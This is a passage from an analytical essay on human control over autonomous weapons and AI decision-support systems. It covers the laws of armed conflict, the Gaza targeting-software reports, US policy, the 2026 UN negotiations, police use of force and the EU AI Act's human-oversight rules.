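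### Letting the human decide first

Christen and colleagues propose that the machine check the human's decision. In the stadium case, the operator could check who is at each site and would choose one without a recommendation. If the system then detected an error, it could flag it and recommend another site, but the operator would make the final decision and be accountable for the result.

Christen and colleagues argue that others can then rightly blame the operator if the mission fails. They also expect this order to speed up decisions, which is less obvious because the operator has to compare the sites without a recommendation and may then have to reconsider.

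They support their proposal with the lunar lander experiment, in which people predicted a human pilot's results better than they predicted an AI's. A machine that checks humans has to predict human mistakes itself. The experiment did not test how well a machine can do this, because the predictors were people.

Their main illustration is the kindergarten party. When the machine decides first, people blame the operator for the children's deaths, although the operator could hardly have known better. When the human decides first, the operator checks the people in the park and chooses another site, where more people are likely to die. The system intervenes and recommends the park. The operator then makes the final decision, which is clearly theirs whichever site they choose.

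This comparison changes two things at once, because the operator looks at the park only when the human decides first. Adding the two missing cases makes the difference clearer:

| | Operator checks who is in the park | Operator does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Machine decides first | Operator can veto the park and spare the children | The park stands and children die (Christen and colleagues' case) |
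| Human decides first | Operator picks another site and the system objects (Christen and colleagues' case) | Operator probably picks the park because of its low head count, and the system has no reason to object |

In both arrangements, the children's best chance is that the operator checks the site. The order may still matter indirectly, because operators who have to choose a site themselves are plausibly more likely to check it. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning operators to the two arrangements, with the same screen and time limit in each.

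The example also shows the checker at its least helpful. The system still only counts people, so it flags the one choice that took the children into account, and it detects nothing that the operator missed.

### Conditions for using a machine as checker

Christen and colleagues name four points to settle before anyone uses this arrangement:

1. The system must predict human mistakes at least as well as other humans do.
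2. Protocols must specify what happens after it makes a recommendation, so that it is clear who is responsible.
3. It must reduce the operator's stress and uncertainty, even though its objections add information and may add time pressure.
4. Any veto should prevent obvious human errors, which requires rules about when humans may override it.

Matching human predictors is a low standard for a checker. If operators choose well in 95% of cases and the checker objects to 10% of their good choices, it will raise nearly two false alarms for every real error, even if it catches every error.

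False alarms are dangerous if people give in to them. Holbrook and colleagues' participants also decided first, but they usually changed their decisions when a robot objected at random. A stadium operator who behaved like this might choose to spare the children and then bring the drone down on them after the system objected. The operator would formally have made the final decision and would seem to deserve more blame than a supervisor would, although the machine's objection had changed the outcome. A fifth condition should therefore be that tests show operators stick to good choices when the machine wrongly objects.

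Real operators might hold to their own judgment more firmly than the participants in these experiments. A stadium operator could look at the park again, which Holbrook and colleagues' participants could not do with the symbols. The operator and the system might also disagree about values more than facts, and participants in Tolmeijer and colleagues' study rejected nearly half of the AI's suggestions on questions of value. However, the robot in the drone experiments objected in half the rounds, while a good checker would object rarely and usually with reason, which could make its occasional false alarms harder to resist.

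An operator who overrides a machine's objection also takes a personal risk, because the warning will be on record, whereas an operator who gives in can at least blame the machine. Operators may therefore give in even when they think they are right, so the protocols would have to protect those who reasonably override an objection.

### Who may override the machine's veto

Christen and colleagues give the machine a veto but also give the human the final decision, which seems contradictory. If the operator can override the veto, it is only an objection. If nobody can, the machine controls the outcome, and holding the operator responsible for it is unfair. A commander could have the power to override the veto, but the operator may not have time to reach one, as the Iranian operator found before he shot down Flight 752. Firlej and Taeihagh call for guidelines on when a human may override a weapon's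 decision to attack, and a machine that can veto humans would need equally clear guidelines.

Passenger aircraft show that a binding veto can work. Elish explains that an Airbus's flight computers, in normal mode, override any pilot action that would cause a stall, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to keep the plane flying properly. She accepts that highly automated systems have made air travel much safer. But nothing defines the wrong choice between the park and a more crowded site in the way that physics defines a stall.

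The veto can also stop working when people need it most. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and its computers switched to a mode without stall protection. One of the two junior pilots pulled the nose up, the plane stalled, and all 228 people on board died, although the pilots could have recovered by lowering the nose. Both junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in Airbus aircraft, where pilots mainly monitor the systems. Operators who rely on a checker may likewise lose the skill to choose without it.

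A binding veto is easier to defend when it only stops an attack that can wait, because if the machine is wrong, a target usually survives for the time being. If the machine vetoes the operator's crash site in the stadium case, the drone either flies on or comes down where the machine prefers. When delay can kill like this, the machine should be able to object but not veto.

Arkin proposes robots that would monitor mixed teams and report violations, which requires no veto. IEEE Spectrum's *Autonomous Robotic Weapons Could Reduce Civilian Casualties* adds that the robots could provide evidence of those violations. Such reporting is clearly needed, since 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines in the Iraq survey did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant. Reporting afterwards takes no decision away from anyone and adds no time pressure, but it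 would achieve little unless someone outside the unit had to act on the reports.

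## What the law of armed conflict requires

Commanders already have a legal duty to act on reports of violations. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires states to make commanders prevent breaches by their forces and, where necessary, suppress and report them. The protocol also contains the fullest written rules on attacks, so most legal arguments about human control over weapons begin there.

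A lawyer starts by looking for a rule that binds the state in question. The United States and Israel have not joined Additional Protocol I, but both accept that its core principles on attacks bind them as customary law, which arises when states follow a practice because they believe they must. The lawyer then interprets the rule, applies it to a particular use of the weapon and, if someone broke the rule, asks who is responsible. Unlike an ethicist, who can give up a principle that leads to a terrible conclusion, a lawyer has to work with a bad rule until states change it.

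IHL applies only in armed conflict. In peacetime, human rights law governs how a state responds to a drone flying towards a stadium. We therefore assume that an enemy army sends the drone during a war, to see what IHL would require of the operator. We also assume that the people at the crash sites have the same protection as any other civilians, because lawyers disagree about how far IHL protects a state's own civilians from its own weapons.

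### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Additional Protocol I defines an attack as an act of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in defence", so bringing down the drone counts as an attack.

Under the principle of distinction, armed forces may attack only combatants and military objectives, such as weapons and bases. The drone is plainly a military objective. Identifying lawful targets is harder for a weapon that attacks people, because a person's protection can change. Soldiers gain protection when they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight, and civilians lose it while they take a direct part in the fighting. An attacker who doubts whether someone is a civilian must treat that person as one. The treaty also bans indiscriminate attacks, including attacks with a weapon that nobody can aim at a specific military objective.

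Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The law gives no formula for comparing the two. Whether an attack is proportionate depends on what a reasonable attacker would have expected at the time, not on how many civilians it actually kills. Stopping an armed drone on its way to a full stadium would probably justify a considerable risk to people on the ground.

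The duty to take precautions applies most directly to the operator. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to check that the target is military, and must choose weapons and tactics that avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. States generally take "feasible" to mean practicable in the circumstances, including military circumstances.

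Choosing a crash site is part of choosing how to attack, so the operator has to minimise civilian deaths. The treaty does not specify whether that means the fewest expected deaths or the best chance that nobody dies. In the example with 34, 87 and 92 people, an operator could therefore defend choosing either the first site or the third.

Whether the operator broke the law in the version with the kindergarten depends on what they could have checked. If they had a live picture of the park and time to look at it, they probably failed to take a feasible precaution. If they had only head counts and 30 seconds, they probably did what they could. The planners had months to add a camera or exclude parks, so the same duty requires much more of them.

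But even an operator who saw the children might lawfully choose the park. The rules on attacks count civilians without ranking children above adults, although other provisions give children special protection. If fewer people would die in the park than elsewhere, the law gives the operator little reason to pick another site.

The duty to minimise harm can also count against human control. If an army has an autonomous weapon that would achieve the same military result as a supervised one while harming fewer civilians, the duty may require the army to use it. This legal argument parallels the moral argument that a human veto can lead to deaths, and it depends on the same evidence about error rates. Anews reports that the UN human rights office has raised concerns about whether machines can make the complex assessments that international humanitarian law demands.

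### Reviewing a weapon before anyone uses it

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States reviews its weapons under its own policy.

A review of the stadium system would have to consider where the city intends to use it. Reviewers might accept it over a harbour but ask for a camera before the city uses it over a park. However, the treaty does not require states to publish their reviews or let outsiders examine them, so it does not provide the independent check that Heller's proposed certificates would need.

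Software also changes after a review. Under the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December 2025 draft by the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons, states should review any modification that has a significant impact on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wanted the word "significant" removed because it could let states skip reviews. Removing it may go too far, since a routine bug fix would then need a legal review. But the draft lets each state decide which changes are significant, and in software that learns, small changes can add up to a large one.

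It is less clear whether a decision-support system needs a review. A state could argue that software which only ranks targets is neither a weapon nor a means of warfare. That argument is hard to accept if the army organises its attacks around the software's lists, because the software is then part of its method of warfare.

### A human judgement or a lawful result

Lawyers disagree about whether these rules already require human judgement in each attack or only a lawful result. The case for human judgement rests on the wording of the rules, which address "those who plan or decide upon" an attack and require them to verify, expect and anticipate. The GGE on LAWS draft adds that IHL imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". On this reading, a machine can't weigh civilian harm on a commander's behalf.

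Those who think a lawful result is enough can accept all of this. They can say that a commander makes the required judgement by choosing a weapon that will attack only lawful targets where it is sent. Similarly, an artillery officer judges the target area and does not have to approve each shell.

Much of the disagreement is about how many strikes one human judgement can cover, and the treaty does not define where one attack ends and the next begins. Suppose a drone circles over a valley for a day and destroys six vehicles. If each strike was a separate attack, somebody had to judge each one, but if all six were part of one attack, a single judgement in the morning might be enough.

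States have argued for years about how much human control the law requires. In 2025 the expert group's chair asked them whether international humanitarian law always requires human control when a weapon selects and engages a target, or whether control can sometimes be more indirect and come earlier, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a newsletter from Reaching Critical Will, which monitors disarmament talks. An undated list of points for possible consensus, in Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work*, required an operator or commander to exercise judgement over the "operational context". Someone could meet that requirement by assessing the area without ever seeing the individual targets.

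The duty to cancel an attack is a better argument for continuous supervision. If nobody is watching, it can't become apparent to anyone that the target is next to a school. But armies lawfully fire shells and missiles that they can't recall, so the duty can't mean that someone must always be able to stop a weapon. A shell lands within minutes, though, while a weapon such as the Harpy NG can search for hours. The longer a weapon searches, the less the commander's original judgement applies to the place it finally hits.

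The draft's history is some evidence that existing law does not clearly require human control over each attack. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, the chair moved the wording on human judgement and control from the part on existing IHL to the part on duties specific to autonomous weapons. However, the December draft still says that such control "is needed" to comply with international law, which makes it a means of obeying existing rules. The chair was also looking for wording that every state could accept, so its place in the text is limited evidence of what existing law requires.

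Shany and his co-author Yahli Shereshevsky worry about mercy because IHL permits soldiers to attack legitimate targets but does not oblige them to. A weapon that always attacks when it legally may would remove the freedom to hold fire. This is a good reason to want a new rule, but a weaker argument that existing law already requires human control, since permission to hold fire does not imply a duty to keep somebody in place who might use it. They find only some support for meaningful human control in the general principles of IHL, and more in human rights law.

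The most convincing reading of the law is probably that a human has to judge each attack but need not approve every strike within it. They have to judge the use of a particular weapon in a particular place for a limited time, so a good average record is not enough. Suppose a weapon misidentifies 1% of vehicles in the desert and 20% in towns, and nine in ten of its missions take place in the desert. Its overall error rate is about 3% if each mission involves the same number of vehicles, but a commander who sends it into a town has to expect a 20% error rate. Heller's test leads to much the same conclusion, because it compares the weapon with soldiers in a given combat situation.

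### Humanity and the public conscience

Critics of autonomous weapons also rely on the Martens clause, named after Fyodor Martens, a Russian delegate to the Hague peace conference of 1899. In cases that no treaty covers, it leaves civilians and combatants under the protection of custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Additional Protocol I and the GGE on LAWS draft both include a version of the clause.

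The broadest interpretation of the Martens clause is that a weapon is illegal if it offends humanity or the public conscience, even if no other rule forbids it. The narrowest is that the clause is only a reminder that customary law still applies where no treaty does. Many lawyers fall in between and use the clause to interpret unclear rules. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, called the clause an effective means of dealing with rapid changes in military technology. Yet the court did not conclude that using nuclear weapons would be illegal in every case, so the clause seems unlikely to ban autonomous weapons by itself.

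The dictates of the public conscience are also difficult to establish, since answers in polls such as ARI's seem to vary with the wording of the question. The dignity argument fits better under "principles of humanity", especially since the clause also protects combatants, but states disagree about whether dignity rules out such weapons. The clause can support a demanding interpretation of the duty to take precautions, but it is a weak basis for a prohibition that many military powers reject.

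### Who answers for a breach

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when soldiers exceed their orders. So if soldiers launch an autonomous weapon, their state can't escape responsibility by saying the machine chose the target. Lawyers can establish the state's responsibility without measuring how much control the soldiers had over the weapon.

The "effective control" test is about a state's control over people outside its own forces, and has little to do with a person's control over a machine. In 1986 the International Court of Justice considered American support for the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. The United States had financed, trained and equipped them, but the court held that the United States would be responsible for their violations only if it had effective control of the operations in which the violations occurred.

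The test would matter if a state gave autonomous drones to a militia. The state would probably be responsible for an attack if it directed the operation and chose the targets remotely, but probably not if it only supplied the drones, though supplying them might break other rules. The state's responsibility is less clear if its engineers only write the software that determines what the drones recognise as a target. A tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test of "overall control" for organised armed groups, but in 2007 the International Court of Justice declined to use it to decide whether a state was responsible.

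Even when an attack is clearly attributable to a state, somebody has to show that the attack broke a rule. If the planners tested the weapon properly, the operator took every feasible precaution and the software then failed in a way nobody could have foreseen, there may have been no breach, and the victims may have no right to compensation. One proposal that Shany and Shereshevsky list is Rebecca Crootof's idea of "war torts", under which a state could have to pay for serious harm by its autonomous weapons even if nobody committed a war crime.

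Criminal responsibility is harder to establish because it depends on what a person intended and knew. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, attacking civilians is a war crime if the attacker intends it. A disproportionate attack is a crime if the attacker knows that the civilian harm will be clearly excessive. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia ruled that recklessness was enough for some attacks on civilians, but carelessness alone has not been enough.

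Commanders can also be guilty of their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and did not try to prevent or punish them. This rule has limited use for autonomous weapons because a machine can't commit a crime. A commander who knowingly sends such a weapon to kill civilians is guilty directly, like anyone who uses a rifle for that purpose. Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias have proposed a form of commander liability for autonomous cyber weapons, according to Shany and Shereshevsky.

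| Who might answer for the deaths in the park | What someone would have to prove | How likely that is |
|---|---|---|
| The state | Its forces skipped a feasible precaution | Likely if they could have had a live picture |
| The operator, for a war crime | They meant to kill civilians or knew the harm would be clearly excessive | Very unlikely |
| The commander, for a subordinate's crime | A subordinate committed a crime that the commander failed to prevent or punish | Very unlikely, since there was probably no crime |

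Sparrow's responsibility gap is therefore narrower in law than in his argument, because the state may be held responsible even if no individual is criminally liable. Ordinary weapons also often leave a gap in criminal liability, since many civilians die in war through mistakes that are not crimes.

According to a United Nations transcript, one delegation told the expert group that human control is necessary to determine who is legally responsible for a violation. That claim is too strong for states, which are responsible for their soldiers' actions anyway. It is more plausible for individuals, because a record of who saw and approved what makes it easier to prove what each of them knew. The requirement of intent also gives some protection to operators in Elish's moral crumple zone. A newspaper can blame them for not using a veto, but a court would need evidence of more than a failure to notice.

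### Targeting software in Gaza

These rules apply equally when software only recommends targets. The best-known example comes from Gaza, where the facts are in dispute.

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark suspected militants. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in the first weeks of the war. Officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving an attack, mainly to check that the person was male, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. According to two of the sources, the army had decided it could kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant.

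The army denied much of this in a statement to *The Guardian*. It said it did not use AI to identify militants or predict who was one, and that the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that its rules required analysts to examine each target independently, and that it assessed the expected military advantage and civilian harm for each one. It had already acknowledged using another system, the Gospel, which recommends targets to analysts.

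In both accounts, a person approved each target, so neither describes an autonomous weapon. The expert group's draft would not cover these systems because it concerns only autonomous weapons. But the analysts and commanders still had to distinguish military targets from civilians, weigh the harm to civilians and take precautions.

If the officers' account is accurate, the checks were very probably inadequate. An error rate of 10% among 37,000 people would mean about 3,700 people wrongly marked, and checking that a target is male reveals few of these errors, since most of the people wrongly marked are men. The officers also said that the army often attacked marked men in their homes, which suggests it had more time than an air-defence crew facing a missile. A proper review of the intelligence was therefore probably feasible.

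A fixed limit on civilian deaths can be legal, for example if a senior officer has to approve any attack expected to exceed it. But proportionality requires comparing the expected civilian harm with the military advantage of each attack, and nobody was doing that if 15 deaths were automatically acceptable for any junior militant.

If the army's account is accurate, analysts used the software as one source among several and reached their own conclusions. That could be lawful, depending on how well they did it. The published reports do not show which account is right. Investigators would need the records of individual strikes to determine that, including what the software recommended, what the analyst looked at and for how long.

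Critics of such systems worry that automation bias makes human control nominal, as Shany and Shereshevsky note. Holbrook and colleagues' drone experiments give this worry some support, because participants usually deferred to the robot even when they had unlimited time to think. Requiring analysts to take more than 20 seconds might therefore not be enough unless they also have independent evidence to check.

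### What US policy adds

The United States relies on an internal policy, Directive 3000.09, which the defence department issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The 2023 version was still in force in March 2026. Sari (2026), a legal paper on target selection, uses that version.

The directive applies the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" to all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. A 2018 US government paper explains that no single level suits every weapon and situation, and that people need not control the weapon manually. But they must make the broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use it, and determine that its use complies with the law of war. The policy is thus close to the view that one human judgement can cover several strikes.

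The directive is more specific about procedure, requiring the department to test a weapon under realistic conditions and against enemies who adapt to it. The weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request input from the operator. Trained operators must be able to understand the display easily. If machine learning changes the weapon, the department must test it again.

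Autonomous weapons that the directive covers also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use in the field. The deputy secretary of defence can waive this review for urgent military need, though Congress now requires the department to report any waiver. Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that a human has selected, are generally exempt from this review.

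These requirements would probably have exposed the stadium system's inability to recognize children, but they don't determine whether it would be acceptable. Because the directive is not a treaty, the department can change it and only has to notify Congress within 30 days.

A dispute in 2026 showed that the effect of such standards depends on who interprets them. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude AI models, had a contract with the defence department but refused to let it use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department insisted on being able to use Claude for all lawful purposes. In a public statement that February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. A department spokesman replied that the department did not want to build autonomous weapons that operate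 without human involvement.

The department then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation. These interim decisions did not settle whether autonomous weapons are lawful. The two sides disagreed about whether a supplier could impose a limit that goes beyond the law, though neither publicly argued for removing humans altogether. A company can set such a limit by contract, but the limit lasts only as long as the contract and does not bind the department's other suppliers.

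### The search for a treaty

Internationally, the United States opposes fixed formulas such as "meaningful human control" or "context-appropriate human judgment and control", according to *Human Responsibility Retained*, an essay from West Point's Lieber Institute for the law of war. But the United States helped draft eleven guiding principles that the expert group adopted in 2019. The principles confirm that international humanitarian law (IHL) applies to these weapons and that humans can't delegate responsibility for obeying it to machines.

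In 2023 the member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons asked the group to formulate elements of a possible instrument by consensus. The December 2025 draft prohibits using an autonomous weapon if nobody can anticipate and limit its effects as IHL requires. To put human judgement and control into practice, it says that states should:

- have a human assess the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command
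- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements
- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its mission without human intervention
- make sure that someone can deactivate it in time, or that it can deactivate or destroy itself
- keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects

Under the draft, states should also provide understandable displays and training, and reduce automation bias as far as possible. None of this requires a human to approve each strike. Most of it describes what the distant commander in the stadium case did when she restricted the system to match days and excluded parks. But the list does not specify how long a weapon may search or how large an area it may cover, so two armies could apply it very differently.

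The group then had to turn the draft into a report every state could accept. On 3 September 2026 the chair explained that he had deleted a paragraph, which Austria said had dealt with manufacturing, among other things. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. Delegates negotiated the paragraphs on human control informally that evening. Switzerland had already called the text a minimum basis for moving forward.

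The group adopted its report by consensus at the end of the session. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that the report affirms the need for human control and judgement to comply with international law. But Russia, the United States and others had insisted on changes, and the final version no longer mentions ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair said afterwards that the report still requires people to be able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects. That requirement keeps part of the idea of predictability, but a buyer could understand that a weapon often fails and still use it.

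States immediately interpreted the report in different ways. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said in a statement on the final report that its references to "control and human judgment" create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control. At the preparatory meeting, Russia said that human control is important but that each state should decide what form it takes, while Austria said that humans must always remain in control. States accept that human control matters for obeying IHL, but they have not agreed on who has to exercise it, when, or over how many strikes.

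On 29 October 2026, 163 states voted for a UN resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it, and nine states abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. The vote took place in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) points out in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), although news reports attribute it to the General Assembly itself.

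Three years earlier, the same committee had adopted a resolution by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Computer Weekly's *UN disarmament body calls for global action on autonomous weapons* reports that this earlier text only asked the UN secretary-general to collect states' views and report on them. Support held steady while the request became much stronger. But a General Assembly resolution of this kind is not binding, and the states that voted against it include some of the leading developers of military AI.

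The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November for their five-yearly review conference. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating rules to limit machines that kill without human control or accountability. The United States had proposed a five-year process towards a non-binding instrument, while the ICRC and campaign groups wanted a treaty within a year, according to The Times of Israel's *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’*. By September, 70 of the convention's 128 members had supported negotiations, but the convention decides by consensus, so a single objection could block them.

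CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports that early on 21 November the conference agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing itself to binding rules. The expert group will develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate one immediately.

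The group now has to produce an instrument rather than just hold another round of discussion, but this is still much less than the 163 states asked for. In *Stepping back from the brink*, Sauer (2021) argued that a binding duty to keep meaningful human control would be hard to achieve in this forum, partly because it needs new diplomatic language and partly because autonomy is militarily valuable. The experts have made progress on the language, but only by leaving the hardest questions open. The military obstacle has probably grown. Even if the group recommends a binding protocol and no member blocks it, it will bind only the states that join it.

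## What the law requires of police, border and rescue services

The UN talks on autonomous weapons concern weapons of war, so even a binding protocol would do little to restrain the police. Police officers, border guards and rescuers mostly work outside armed conflict, so human rights law usually governs their use of force. Those in the European Union will also have to follow the AI Act, a 2024 law that requires human oversight of many AI systems and specifies what the overseer must be able to do.

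### Force as a last resort

Under the UN's 1990 principles on firearms, police officers may kill intentionally only when this is strictly unavoidable to protect life. The European Convention on Human Rights similarly allows lethal force only if it is "absolutely necessary", for example to defend someone from violence. A police officer who finds a murder suspect asleep therefore has to arrest him. The rules for soldiers are looser and allow them to shoot a sleeping enemy combatant, because belonging to the enemy's forces is generally enough to make someone a target.

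The officer therefore has to judge what this particular person is doing and whether a warning or an arrest would be enough. Brehm (2017) concludes in *Defending the Boundary* that this leaves extremely little room for autonomous weapons, which select people by category. A gun that fires at anyone who climbs a fence might be lawful around an army camp in wartime if only enemy fighters ever come near. At a peacetime border, the climber could be a refugee or a smuggler, and a guard may not kill either just for climbing.

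Brehm wants a person to be "continuously and actively (personally) engaged" in every use of force outside combat. This is much stricter than the law of armed conflict, which probably allows one judgement to cover several strikes. Her rule is an interpretation of the law, since no treaty contains it and courts have seldom dealt with automated killing. It is convincing for weapons that sort people by a few features. If a machine could assess threats as individually as an officer can, Brehm would have to rely more on her other requirement, that humans be able to explain the reasoning behind an algorithm's decision.

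Under human rights law, a state can also be responsible for a killing when the person who fired made an honest mistake. In 1988 British soldiers shot dead three members of the IRA in Gibraltar. Their superiors had told them that the three had a car bomb and could set it off by pressing a button, but the suspects were unarmed and carried no detonator. In *McCann v. United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the soldiers honestly believed what they had been told. It still found, by ten votes to nine, that the United Kingdom had violated the right to life, partly because the authorities had not allowed enough for the possibility that their intelligence was wrong. The same reasoning should apply if an officer shoots a man because software wrongly identified him as armed. The state would be responsible for presenting a guess as a fact, even if the officer was not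 to blame for believing it.

In peacetime, the stadium case also raises the problem that the people at the crash site threaten nobody. In 2006 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner, because shooting it down would treat the passengers as mere objects. A human would have given the order, so human control was not enough to make it lawful.

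The stadium drone has no passengers, and the state aims at the drone rather than at the people below, so the European Court's judgment on the 2002 Moscow theatre siege may be a closer guide. The Court accepted the decision to pump in a gas that endangered the hostages, because many more lives were at risk, but condemned the poor planning of the rescue. By that reasoning, bringing down the drone could be lawful if the planners had done what they could to protect the people underneath. They would find it hard to defend a system that cannot detect who is in the park.

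### What the AI Act covers

The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The exemption depends on the purpose, not on who runs the system. The stadium system would be exempt if an army used it only for defence, but not if police used it for ordinary crime prevention. The boundary is less clear for counter-terrorism, which governments may describe as either police work or national security.

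Most of the Act's duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. For the police, these include lie detectors and software that assesses the reliability of evidence or the risk that someone will reoffend. For border services, they include tools that assess the risk a traveller poses or help to decide asylum claims. None of these categories obviously covers software that picks a crash site for a drone, so the Act may not require careful oversight of such software, even though a poor choice of site could kill bystanders.

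It is more explicit about rescue work. The high-risk list in Statewatch's *Annex I* includes systems that evaluate emergency calls, dispatch police, firefighters or medical aid, set priorities for dispatch, or triage emergency patients. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives examples:

| High-risk | Not high-risk under this heading |
|---|---|
| Classifies calls to 112, the EU emergency number, by urgency and routes responders | Transcribes unclear calls and picks out relevant keywords |
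| Listens during a call for signs of a life-threatening emergency and helps the call-taker classify it | Identifies areas that are likely to flood |
| Predicts a wildfire's path and recommends where to send crews | Models how a wildfire may spread |

The distinction is whether the software evaluates the call or influences who gets help. This can be hard to determine, since a call-taker who sees "not breathing" highlighted on a screen may well treat the call differently. The gas-mask drone in Tolmeijer and colleagues' experiment would probably be high-risk because it involves a decision about where to send help.

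The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that, under the Commission's non-binding draft guidelines of May 2026, adding a human does not change a system's classification. But some systems that pose no significant risk are exempt, including those meant to improve the result of a completed human activity. This might cover certain machines that check human decisions. For example, software that reviews last month's ambulance dispatches for mistakes could qualify. Software that flags a mistake while the ambulance is still on its way should not qualify, because it would influence who gets help.

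Blomberg and colleagues (2021) tested such a live check in a Copenhagen trial. Software analysed emergency calls and, in a randomly chosen half of the calls where it detected a suspected cardiac arrest, alerted the dispatcher. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of confirmed cardiac arrests with an alert and 90.5% without one, a difference that could be due to chance. Across all calls, the software alone detected more cardiac arrests than unaided dispatchers, but fewer than one in five of its alerts were correct, so dispatchers had good reason to treat them with caution. The result shows that people who are given capable software and are free to ignore it do not necessarily make better decisions.

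### What the overseer must be able to do

Article 14 of the Act sets out the oversight duty, and the European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text. The first paragraph requires providers, who develop a system or have it developed, to design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Under the second paragraph, oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. An officer treating a possible face match as proof is an obvious example of such misuse.

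The third paragraph adjusts the measures to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the product or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The fourth says what the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's abilities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice when something is wrong
- remain aware that they may rely too much on its output
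- interpret that output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a halt in a safe state

To interpret a face-recognition result, an officer has to know, for instance, that a similarity score of 92 does not mean a 92% chance that the match is correct. To understand the system's limits, the officer needs to know how much a blurred image or a bad camera angle reduces its accuracy.

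The clause on over-reliance is the weakest. Lawmakers were right to name automation bias, but a provider might try to comply by putting a warning on the screen, and people can be aware of a bias without resisting it. Holbrook and colleagues' participants usually deferred to a robot that had told them it could be wrong.

The power to disregard the output matters only if the overseer has the time and authority to use it, which is partly the deployer's responsibility. Under Article 26, as set out on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. They must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it poses a serious risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the system records confirmation times, these logs could show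 that an officer confirmed a match after three seconds.

Article 14 does not specify how many mistakes an overseer has to catch. Kowalczewska (2024), in *Human oversight and risk-based approach to artificial intelligence*, reports the criticism that it gives providers procedures to follow but little guidance on whether oversight works. The Act also requires providers to test high-risk systems to find the best ways of managing their risks. Human oversight is one of those ways, so a regulator could argue that providers have to test the overseers together with the software. The Act doesn't say this explicitly, so whether providers must do so is likely to depend on technical standards and how regulators apply them.

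Before the Act existed, Koulu (2020) argued in *Human Control over Automation* that EU policy relied on human oversight while ignoring research on its shortcomings. The Act's clause on automation bias partly addresses this criticism. Koulu also warned that once human oversight is a legal procedure, it becomes harder to ask whether it works, and the Act does not resolve that problem.

### When the rules start to apply

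The high-risk rules do not yet apply to anyone. Under the 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, they apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as machinery, according to *Article 113*. National Law Review notes that the police systems on the list had been due to comply by 2 August 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the changes to delays in technical standards and national enforcement arrangements.

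The amendment left the text of Article 14 unchanged but weakened a general duty to teach staff about AI. Organisations previously had to do their best to ensure a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among staff. They now have to take measures to support its development, but do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Overseers of high-risk systems will still need training.

### Live and later face recognition

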